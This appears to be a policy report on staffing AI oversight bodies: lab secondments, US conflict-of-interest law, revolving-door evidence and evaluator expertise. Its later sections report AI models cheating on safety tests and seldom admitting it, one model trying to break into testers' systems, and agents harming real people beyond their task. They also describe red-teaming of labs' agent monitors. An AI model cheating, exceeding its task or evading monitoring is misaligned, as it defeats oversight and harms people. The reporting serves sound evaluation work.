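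The US testing centre offered guest researcher arrangements in December 2025, when it was still called CAISI. Guests work with NIST staff and equipment. According to NIST's *Guest Researchers*, the domestic programme is for US citizens and makes its results public, because the agreement does not provide for confidentiality. NIST's *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* also bars guests from projects that could involve another organisation's trade secrets, unless NIST approves an exception. A lab's employee could therefore help NIST develop a public benchmark but could not normally test a rival's unreleased model.

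In Britain, people seconded to the civil service normally stay on their employer's payroll, and the department reimburses some or all of the cost. AISI could borrow lab staff this way, but there is little public evidence that it has done so on any scale. It has instead hired people from the labs, including its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind.

### Outside pay and financial interests

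Two American criminal laws cause most of the difficulty. The first, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work and anyone else from paying it. The Office of Legal Counsel looks for an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government job. It considers, among other things, how much business the paying company does with the agency, whether the employee could influence the agency on the company's behalf, and whether people on other kinds of leave from the company get the same benefits.

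The Office of Legal Counsel applied this test to a hypothetical employee of a large listed company. In December 2024, the company granted the employee shares that would vest every quarter for three years if the employee stayed. The employee joined a federal agency in January 2026. The company had set the amount and dates before anyone discussed government service, so the office concluded that the shares generally rewarded earlier work and could continue to vest.

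This conclusion has limits that matter for AI labs. A new grant of shares during government service could break the law. If a company has discretion over a grant, it should make it before it starts choosing whom to nominate. The lawyers did not consider shares in start-ups, and they assumed that employees would work on technology projects and not make policy. They also warned of problems if a company's contract was large for a small agency. A frontier lab whose main product the agency examines is very different from their example, though keeping the engineer off matters that involve the lab would address much of the problem.

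The other law, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids federal employees from taking a substantial part in a particular matter, such as an investigation of one company, if it would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The interests of a spouse, an outside employer or a prospective employer count too. Special government employees are not exempt. According to LawAI, shares can create a conflict as soon as they are granted, before any vest. The Department of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance and Disqualification* (2025) warns special government employees that a family holding of more than $15,000 in a company's stock is a conflict, and the engineer's $1.6 million is over 100 times that amount.

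The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. Selling the shares (divestment) removes the financial interest but is often impractical. Semafor's *Ethics rules pose obstacles to Trump’s Silicon Valley backers joining government* notes that start-up shares are hard to sell and that some companies prohibit sales. Unvested shares can't be sold at all, and a company that speeds up vesting may be providing outside pay under section 209.

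An agency can also waive section 208 in writing if it decides the interest is too small to affect the employee's work. That decision would be hard to justify for a $1.6 million interest held by someone earning less than $190,000.

In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, OPM director Kupor (2026) argues that almost everyone the government wants to borrow from industry has deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable". That is probably true of senior lab staff. But Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that letting someone with AI stock advise the government on AI "would have been a no-go" in that administration. He doubted that recusal would be easy to manage and did not want ethics lawyers to "babysit" such people.

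Officials who run a loan scheme can also have conflicts of interest. In August 2026 the watchdog group CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate the agency's director, Scott Kupor, alleging that he had a financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner (*Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest*, 2026).

### One engineer and two assessments

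Suppose the engineer with $1.6 million in unvested options joins an American AI overseer for two years, and the overseer asks for help assessing a rival lab's new model.

Section 208 may allow an engineer on loan from one lab to evaluate a rival's model if the work is routine. Adding one more score to a public comparison of models would have only a speculative effect on the value of the engineer's stock options. But if the engineer recommended delaying the rival's model, the rival's customers might go straight to the engineer's employer. The Justice Department's opinion assumed a stricter rule, under which loaned staff stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". There are so few frontier labs that a serious finding about one is likely to affect the others.

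The rival would object to showing an unreleased model, and perhaps its safety methods, to someone who will soon return to a competitor. Since CAISSI depends on voluntary cooperation, the rival could refuse. The EU AI Office can demand access, but it would still have to protect the rival's secrets.

Next, the overseer asks the engineer to assess their own employer. Section 208 plainly forbids this without a waiver. Giving up the options would not help, because the engineer is still on leave from the lab, so the lab's interests count as the engineer's own. The engineer would have to resign with no arrangement to return, which would turn the loan into an ordinary hire.

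Loaned staff are less useful under stricter recusal rules. Suppose five labs each lent two engineers. If each engineer had to avoid only their own employer, eight of the ten could help assess any one lab. If they also had to avoid their employer's rivals, none could.

Even under the strict version, loaned engineers could build testing software, teach permanent staff how labs now train models, and study open-weight models, which contain few secrets that still need protecting. They would normally still owe their employer confidentiality, so they could not tell the overseer everything they know. An overseer should therefore expect a loan to improve its methods but not to reveal much about what the lending lab is hiding.

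### A reserve for emergencies

Loans look most attractive in a crisis. In November 2025 LawAI argued that the US government should prepare to bring in AI experts within days if, for example, a thief stole a frontier model or an AI agent spread across computer networks. Employing hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive pay would cost too much, and most people with current knowledge work outside government. The existing routes for bringing them in take months.

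LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit experts from labs, universities and nonprofits, complete their security checks in advance and train them together, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their normal jobs until a crisis, then serve as special government employees. The government would pay them, and their employers could legally top up that pay to their usual salary.

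A reserve would be cheap to maintain. A top-level security clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost about $1 million, plus training and administration. Employing them full time at $253,100 each would cost over $50 million a year. OPM could create a hiring category for the reserve without Congress, but higher pay would probably need new legislation.

The choice of agency could affect who joins. The Department of Homeland Security has the most experience with emergencies, but several researchers at frontier labs told LawAI that they would be less willing to work for it, because of its bureaucracy or because they objected to its work. NIST understands the technology better but has little money and little experience of crises.

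A reserve also has the same conflict of interest as other loans, and the conflict is more serious in an emergency. If a lab's model caused the emergency, the reservists who knew it best would probably work for that lab. LawAI suggests waivers for particular cases and rules that keep sensitive information from people with conflicts. A simpler answer is for the lab to send its engineers as its own representatives. They could explain the model and help contain the damage, while officials with no stake in the lab decided what the lab must do.

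The lab might also want its experts back. LawAI points out that a crisis makes them more valuable to their employer just when the government needs them. A reserve would be more dependable if several labs and nonprofits could supply each skill.

### What earlier secondments show

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has borrowed scientists from universities for decades, mostly under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), to help choose which research to fund. These scientists know what is happening in their fields and return to their universities after a few years. They stay out of decisions on applications from their own institutions, which limits their work only slightly because NSF deals with hundreds of universities. At an AI overseer that supervises five labs, staff on loan from one of them would have to stay out of a much larger share of decisions.

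NSF's inspector general calculated in 2013 that a scientist on loan cost about $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee, partly because NSF covered university salaries above the federal limit. In 2018 GAO recommended that NSF evaluate the scheme's results, so even a large, long-running programme can leave it unclear whether borrowed experts make better decisions.

Britain's Takeover Panel, which regulates company takeovers, is closer to an overseer. It combines permanent staff with secondees from law firms, investment banks and accounting firms, who usually stay for about two years. The Panel often has to rule quickly during a live bid, so recent experience of deals is valuable. But the secondees' employers mostly advise the companies in a bid and are seldom the target of a ruling, whereas the labs lending staff to an AI overseer would be the companies it examines.

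Secondees can also cause problems after they return to their employers. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest accounting firms for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law and then advising clients on how to use the same law to pay less tax. The firms answered that their staff gave technical advice and did not make policy. That defence does not address the committee's main concern, because a person who helped write a complicated rule knows its weaknesses better than almost anyone.

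An engineer who returns to an AI lab after working at the overseer would know which tests it runs and which behaviour they miss. American law permanently bars former federal employees from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on substantially, such as the assessment of one model, if the government still has an interest in it. The law generally does not stop them from using what they learned about the overseer's methods.

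Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation. An obvious leak might lead to prosecution, but it would be much harder to detect an engineer who avoided an approach after seeing it fail at a rival lab.

### How far to rely on loans

When knowledge goes out of date quickly, loans work better than long careers because each new secondee arrives up to date. If paperwork and learning the job take up the first six months of each loan, the best length of stay under the earlier half-life model is about a year and a half. Keeping 20 secondees in post would then require about 13 new ones every year. Someone would have to recruit and vet each of them, and permanent staff would have to keep explaining the same procedures.

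Short stays weaken institutional memory. An inspector needs to know what a lab promised last year, how it explained an earlier failure and which of its reassurances proved wrong. A secondee can write this down before leaving, but notes rarely capture everything. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for federal technology fellows to stay. The bill might help an overseer keep young recruits who have no job waiting for them, but an engineer with valuable shares at a lab would still have a strong reason to go back.

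The lending lab also keeps some power over its people. Either side can end an IPA loan at any time, although OPM advises giving 30 days' notice when possible. An older version of NIST's *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* also let the guest's employer end the arrangement at any time. A company cannot order a Tech Force employee to leave a federal job, but the employee's shares vest only while the company still employs them. The lab could take away up to $1.6 million by dismissing the engineer in the example.

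Few labs would punish a secondee so openly. But the engineer may hope for a promotion or a place on an interesting project after returning, and that hope can sway the engineer even if the lab makes no threat. Recusal keeps the engineer away from the lab's own case, but it doesn't remove the temptation to argue for weaker tests or lighter rules for every lab.

A government could reduce this pressure by requiring labs to guarantee each secondee's job and existing shares until the loan ends. The labs would have to offer the same guarantee to employees on other comparable leave, since a special benefit for government service could violate section 209. The overseer could also pair each secondee with a permanent employee who learns the same methods, and keep enough permanent staff to finish any assessment if a lab suddenly withdrew all its people.

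## Do regulators with industry ties go easier on industry?

A secondee has a job at a lab to go back to. An engineer the overseer hires outright may hope to get a lab job later, and that hope could affect how they treat the labs in the meantime. Economists who study the revolving door, the movement of people between regulators and the companies they regulate, make opposite predictions about that effect.

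One theory is that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them, a form of what economists call regulatory capture that needs no explicit deal. The other is that regulators become stricter, because companies want to hire people who have shown they know the rules well. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) calls this "regulatory schooling". It has its own danger, because officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules gain from making them complicated.

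To tell whether officials are trading favours or showing off their skill, a researcher would want to see every decision an official made, including decisions to do nothing, and know who hired the official afterwards. Officials who are trading favours would probably be softer on a future employer than on similar companies, especially when that employer is hiring, while those showing off their skill would probably be strict with everyone. Comparing officials who leave with those who stay is less useful, because the most skilled officials may both do the best work and get the most job offers.

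### Bank regulators and SEC lawyers

Lucca and colleagues used a professional networking website to collect the career histories of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a practice, in each state and year. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Instead, more left, which fits the schooling prediction.

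Lucca and colleagues admit that the test is indirect. State totals don't show whether the regulators who left were the strict ones, and troubled banks may hire former regulators regardless of how they behaved. But there is similar evidence on auditors. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) cites research showing that audit firms hire former PCAOB staff after bad PCAOB inspection reports, presumably for help fixing their audits.

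deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, looked at individual cases. They traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

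The SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency had been the toughest enforcers. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm in the top quarter for such work had brought 28% higher damages and had more often led to criminal cases and charges against chief executives. But on some of these measures, enforcement was weaker when the lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or later joined a firm with many former SEC lawyers.

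The largest gap in this evidence is that the data begin only after the SEC has filed a case. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could recommend dropping the investigation, and deHaan and colleagues had no records of investigations that ended without charges.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) takes a third approach, examining financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. On the day a hire was announced, the firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% more than the industry's, so investors expected some benefit, which could have come from favours or from expertise. In the following quarter, the firm's firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firm borrowed less. Nothing similar happened when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it.

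This suggests the firms wanted help managing risk. Shive and Forster also found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. However, they could count only public actions, and bank supervisors do much of their work through private warnings.

### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Many examiners later join such firms. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical field, so an examiner can't help a favoured firm by choosing its easiest cases.

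Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, even after accounting for how generous each examiner was overall and how successful each firm usually was. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer. These firms might have hired them but never did.

Two further results make favours to prospective employers the most likely explanation. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality, since patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

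Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found signs of leniency across the American government. Federal employees whose base salary reaches a certain threshold may not contact their former agency on behalf of others for a year after leaving. In 33 agencies, an unusually large number of employees earned just under the threshold. About half the staff in those agencies seemed willing to give up an average of $6,400 in pay to avoid the restriction.

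The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013. Salaries at the agency began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended, and attorneys above the threshold then did more enforcement work. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the hope of an outside job had made these attorneys lenient. Alternatively, the attorneys may have worked harder for promotion within the SEC because their outside prospects were poorer.

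### Why the findings differ

The two studies of SEC lawyers measured different things, so their apparently conflicting results may both be right. A lawyer who hopes to join a defence firm might bring fewer cases but fight hard in those that reach court, where the firm can see how well the lawyer performs. This lawyer would count as tough in the study by deHaan and colleagues, but as enforcing less in the one by Kalmenovitz and colleagues.

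How visible a regulator's work is probably explains much of the wider disagreement. An SEC lawsuit is public, and many law firms can judge how well the government's lawyer handled it. The lawyer's future employer is usually not the company being sued, and a defence firm may even benefit from a tough SEC because frightened companies need more lawyers. Patent examiners make many small decisions that few people notice. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp". The firm that receives the patent knows the examiner's name and may later hire them.

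An AI overseer would do both kinds of work. If it publishes a new test and shows that several models fail it, every lab can see the skill involved, and the engineer who designed the test gains by being rigorous. But much of the work would be more like examining patents. Staff would have to decide whether a gap in a safety report matters, or whether a worrying test result deserves another week of investigation. Usually only a few colleagues and the lab, a possible employer, would know about the decision.

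The small number of labs makes this worse. Patent examiners favoured the firm that later hired them, but also other nearby firms that might have, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. An engineer who wants to work at any frontier lab has a reason to be lenient with all of them. Keeping the engineer off one company's case would not remove that incentive, and comparing how the engineer treated different labs would not reveal the leniency.

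Publishing results therefore protects against leniency as well as helping with recruitment. When CAISSI stopped publishing, its staff lost their main way to impress future employers by being strict.

### Would higher pay weaken the pull?

Raising public salaries makes a later private job less tempting, but the patent study suggests that even a moderate pay gap can tempt examiners. After about two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, including bonuses. Someone with a law degree can start at a private firm on as much as $160,000, which is 54% more than the top of that range.

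Even an exemption that let the overseer pay AI specialists $400,000 would make industry jobs less tempting mainly for people early in their careers. A senior researcher could still move to an AI company and earn about $986,000, more than twice as much.

No study has measured how much less lenient regulators become when a government narrows their pay gap with industry. The nearest evidence concerns the agencies where Kalmenovitz and colleagues found salaries clustering below the threshold. These agencies attract more lobbying from high-paying industries, which fits the idea that private pay matters, but they also have more power and independence than most.

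Bank regulators' careers suggest that a pay exemption alone does not retain staff in the long run. According to Lucca and colleagues, 88% of bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner. Retention fell despite the 1989 pay exemption, while pay in finance was rising quickly. People who started in 1988 and later put their careers online may not be typical, so the true decline could be smaller or larger.

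Higher pay could also reduce leniency by persuading staff to stay longer. If they stay for six years instead of two, a third as many leave each year, and fewer are likely to be looking for their next job at any time. But shorter stays make it easier to keep the staff's knowledge of frontier AI current. An overseer might therefore have long-serving employees make the final decisions about individual labs and use recent arrivals mainly to develop tests and teach.

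### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period limits what former officials may do for a time after they leave government. In the United States, most of these rules restrict former officials' contact with the government but let them take a job in industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* lists a one-year limit on lobbying for certain senior officials, a two-year limit for the most senior, and a permanent ban on switching sides in a specific matter.

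A pay exemption would bring many more of an overseer's staff under the one-year rule. The rule's salary threshold is 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, or about $197,200 in base pay in 2026. Base pay on the General Schedule never reaches that threshold, but an AI overseer's engineer with a base salary of $250,000 would exceed it.

The one-year rule would have little effect on that engineer, who could leave to train models at a lab the next day. It bars former officials from trying to influence their old agency on behalf of a new employer, but lets them advise colleagues behind the scenes. The rule is a more serious obstacle for lawyers and policy specialists, whom companies often hire to deal with the government. Some of them might turn down a raise to avoid it. Congressional staff have faced a similar rule since 2007, and PoliSciData's *Postemployment Ban Prompts Staff To Sort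 Into Lower-Paid Jobs* describes research by Elisa Wirsching on how they responded to it.

In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) fitted a mathematical model to their payroll data to estimate what other policies would do.

| Change in policy | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of people willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the one-year restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
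| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Make lenient officials twice as likely to be caught and reprimanded | −50% | −4.1% |

By these estimates, checking officials' work is far more effective than restricting what they do after they leave. An overseer could assign assessments at random, have a second person repeat some of them, and require written reasons for dropping a concern. The loss of 4.1% of potential recruits matters because AI specialists are already scarce, but it is small next to the fall in leniency. The estimates are averages for the federal workforce, though, and AI engineers may respond differently.

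A government could go further and ban its former AI staff from working for any frontier lab for a year. American law has a narrower rule for banking, under which a bank's senior examiner generally cannot take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. The examiner can still work for thousands of other banks, whereas an AI engineer has only a few frontier labs to choose from.

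Suppose a senior researcher works at the overseer for two years at $400,000 a year, and a ban then keeps them from joining a lab at $986,000 for one year. If they earn $200,000 at a university that year, the ban costs them $786,000, or $393,000 for each year of public service. That is almost as much as their government salary. The overseer could pay departing staff during the wait, but at full salary this would raise the salary cost of each two-year stay by half.

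The wait would also make the researcher's own knowledge less current, and so less valuable to a lab. One advantage is that anything the researcher had learned about a rival's secrets would be out of date too. A ban might therefore be justified for the few people who see the most sensitive material. For everyone else, the loss of talent would probably outweigh the benefit.

The SEC once made a similar argument about recruitment. It exempted many of its middle managers from cooling-off rules because, it said, the rules made it hard to attract people from industry. Its inspector general warned in 2011 that the exemption invited abuse. According to Project On Government Oversight's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*, the SEC ended the exemption in 2013, saying it no longer had undue difficulty filling those posts. The higher salaries it had paid since 2002 may have helped, but so may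 job cuts at law and financial firms after the 2008 crisis.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that average cooling-off periods differ widely between public bodies and argues against a single rule for all. British and EU rules already leave more to case-by-case judgement. Civil servants who leave AISI may need approval for a new job. For up to two years after someone leaves the European Commission, it can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests or attach conditions to it.

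### Hiring from the labs, and the case of Collin Burns

A regulator's past employer could influence their decisions as much as a future one. The limited evidence is mostly reassuring. In cases handled by SEC lawyers, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who came from private law firms and those who didn't, though this part of their sample was small.

Duchin and Wang studied the people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022, about 69% of whom had worked in the private sector. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year and issued more complex rules under leaders with private-sector experience than under others. The comparison controls for lasting differences between agencies and for the year, but presidents may choose business people when an agency has more to do.

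Experience at a lab can still count against a candidate for political reasons. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the US testing centre, then called CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, says the White House realised only then that he had worked there.

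*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a vaguer account from a Commerce Department official, who said that while Burns was still going through the paperwork, the department had decided to move in a different direction. At the time, the government was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. The secretary of war had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

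A former lab employee may have a real conflict of interest, but the department did not publicly give one as its reason. Burns had no time to show whether he would favour Anthropic, so the episode is not evidence of how lab researchers behave as regulators. Other researchers can see from it that they could give up valuable shares for a public job and lose that job within a week because of a quarrel they had no part in.

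If each administration rejected people from labs it disliked, an overseer would have far fewer experts to choose from, even if it could pay more. Only a handful of labs are at the frontier, so excluding even one rules out a good part of the people with current expertise in frontier AI.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no ties to an AI lab, but choosing him did not make the post more stable. Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's science office in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but it had not done so by November.

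People have also moved from governments to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, who had set up Britain's AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of favouritism in office, and the government AI bodies are too small and too new for a study like those of patent examiners or bank regulators. An overseer could make such a study possible later by recording from the start who assessed each model, what they decided and where they went to work next.

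## Must an overseer match the labs' expertise, or only be able to judge their work?

People who have recently worked at a frontier lab are expensive to hire, their knowledge soon goes out of date, and some may be lenient towards a past or future employer. An overseer is therefore better off if it needs only a few of them. The number it needs depends on whether its work requires up-to-date frontier expertise or only the ability to check a model that it could not build.

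### The case for judging without building

Finding a flaw in a piece of work is often much easier than producing it. A critic of a lab's safety argument needs to find only one bad step, and doesn't have to make the thousands of correct decisions that go into training a good model. In May, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. A good social scientist who had never trained a model could have made those objections.

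A legislature can make checking easier still by giving developers the burden of proof. The overseer can then reject a developer's argument until the missing evidence is supplied, without having to show that the model is dangerous. The lab's own well-paid experts therefore do most of the technical work. California's frontier AI law uses a milder version of this idea. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims.

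On this view, good questions and access matter more than skill in training models. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Access to the model's written reasoning helped METR catch many cases of cheating.

Very small teams have also found flaws that the labs' engineers had missed. METR's *Updates* describes two cases from 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI with similar results.

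### The case for matching the labs

A capability test measures the best performance that the testers managed to get out of a model. If they choose poor instructions or give the model the wrong tools, it scores too low and looks safer than it is. Tests of safeguards also depend on the testers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, whose safeguards differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to break them. If the weaker safeguards took an hour to break, the stronger ones would take a working week, and a team that gave up after three days would have found nothing.

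Dangerous abilities can also appear in training before anyone outside the lab has a model to test. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete a complex simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer may therefore create them without trying to. Someone who could interpret the lab's training data might anticipate them earlier than an outsider who receives the finished model.

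Outsiders may not notice what a safety report leaves out. Anthropic's August 2026 report ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. Even an honest report cannot include a problem that the company has missed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by the document, but only by presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. An engineer who had recently worked at a lab would know which measurements it routinely takes, and could ask why some were absent.

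Much of this disagreement is about how far to trust the developer. Evaluative competence works well if a lab answers questions honestly and hands over what it has, but much less well if the lab selects its evidence. After reviewing a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR said that its own review practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

### Regulators that check what they did not make

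Since the late 1990s, large banks have used their own risk models to calculate part of the capital they must hold, once a supervisor approves the models. A supervisor can test such a model without rebuilding it. A typical model estimates the daily trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year. Under 1996 rules from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, up to four such days a year are acceptable, five to nine raise doubts about the model, and ten or more normally lead to a higher capital requirement. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more such days but only about a 0.03% chance of ten or more, so ten are strong evidence that a model is wrong, even if the supervisor cannot follow how it works.

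An AI overseer cannot rely on this method for the worst risks, because a catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen once or never, whereas trading results arrive every day.

The method was also little help with mortgage securities, which seemed safe for years before they lost much of their value. In 2004 the SEC let five large investment banks use their own models to set their capital. The *New York Times* later reported that the agency had assigned seven people to examine the parent companies, which had over $4 trillion in assets. One of the five, Bear Stearns, nearly collapsed in March 2008. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had approved Bear Stearns and three of the others before it finished inspecting them. SEC staff knew about serious shortcomings in how Bear Stearns modelled mortgage risk but did not make the bank correct them.

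Seven people could hardly have followed five banks' models closely enough to work out how much capital was missing. The SEC had been free to pay higher salaries since 2002, but that did not prevent this failure.

A larger staff might not have been enough either. German supervisors had to certify banks' credit models before the banks could use them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loans and found that banks with certified models still systematically underreported risk, especially when they had more to gain from doing so. A lab that measures the danger of its own models has a similar incentive to underreport it.

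The FDA is a better example of how evaluative competence can be enough. Its reviewers judge trials they did not run of drugs they could not have invented. But their task is easier because the law requires the company to prove that the drug is safe and effective, companies often agree trial designs with the FDA in advance, and the FDA's statisticians can reanalyse individual patients' records. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She found the safety evidence inadequate and, without having to prove that the drug was harmful, kept asking for more evidence for over a year, until doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects.

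Kelsey, a physician with a doctorate in pharmacology, based her questions on deep knowledge of how drugs affect the body, though not of how to manufacture them. An AI overseer could hire people with comparable knowledge of how to test models, but it would still lack the FDA's settled trial methods and, in most cases, the developer's raw data.

Nuclear inspectors have better access than almost any other inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases them permanently at each power plant, where they can go almost anywhere and talk to anyone. Yet in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspectors had seen signs of the leak, but GAO concluded in 2004 that they had not recognised how much it mattered, partly because they lacked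 training on this kind of corrosion. They needed that knowledge to understand the leak, but they did not need to know how to design a reactor.

### Running a capability test

Testing an AI model takes more judgement than reading off a score. The Decoder reports that every frontier model AISI examined tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tests. During a task that AISI had set up wrongly and that nobody could have solved, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Models rarely admitted to cheating, and AISI treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed cases. Cheating also badly compromised METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol.

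A model's test score may be too high because the model cheated, or too low because it was poorly instructed. Testers learn to spot both errors by running many tests and reading what the model did at each step. This takes engineering skill and patience, but people can learn to do it without working at a lab. Some of the work also requires a large number of tests. Raconteur reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts, and that every model was vulnerable.

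Testing now requires more security staff than it used to. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber test took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, and that its researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on this with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and by 1 October AISI could resume most testing.

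Experts who are up to date on frontier work are useful here mainly for getting the most out of a model. They know which tools and extra training the labs use, so they can tell colleagues when a low score probably reflects a weak attempt by the testers. One or two in each testing team would probably be enough. The need could grow, because frontier models are becoming harder to measure in general. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns of this problem for abilities that matter for AI research.

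Even expert staff cannot test a model they have no access to. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give AISI access to its next models. By then AISI had more than 100 technical staff but no legal power to require access.

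### Checking a safety report

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic can be used to compare what much the same experts could learn with different amounts of access.

| Month | What METR could use | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| May | The February risk report and some unpublished evidence | The evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion |
| July | Public figures | AI may have multiplied researchers' output by between two and three |
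| October | The internal version of the August report | A review of the section on misaligned models, which METR called "relatively lightweight" |
| November | The internal report, company data and interviews | Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and the August report had understated the acceleration |

The July estimate shows how far an outsider can get with a simple formula. METR (2026) supposed that researchers used to spend a share β of their time writing code, and that AI then multiplied their output of code by M. A standard economic model of production gives:

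increase in a researcher's output = M^β

If a researcher spent half their time coding and the amount of code rose eightfold, their output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mainly speeds up less important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Any competent economist could do this calculation, but its weak point is the eightfold increase, because AI may write longer code than people do for the same job. If only half the volume counted as real output, M would be 4 and the answer would be 2. If only a quarter did, the answer would be 1.4. METR noted that Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of this doubt. Researchers' output is also not the same as the speed at which models improve, so the July estimate could not have replaced the November one.

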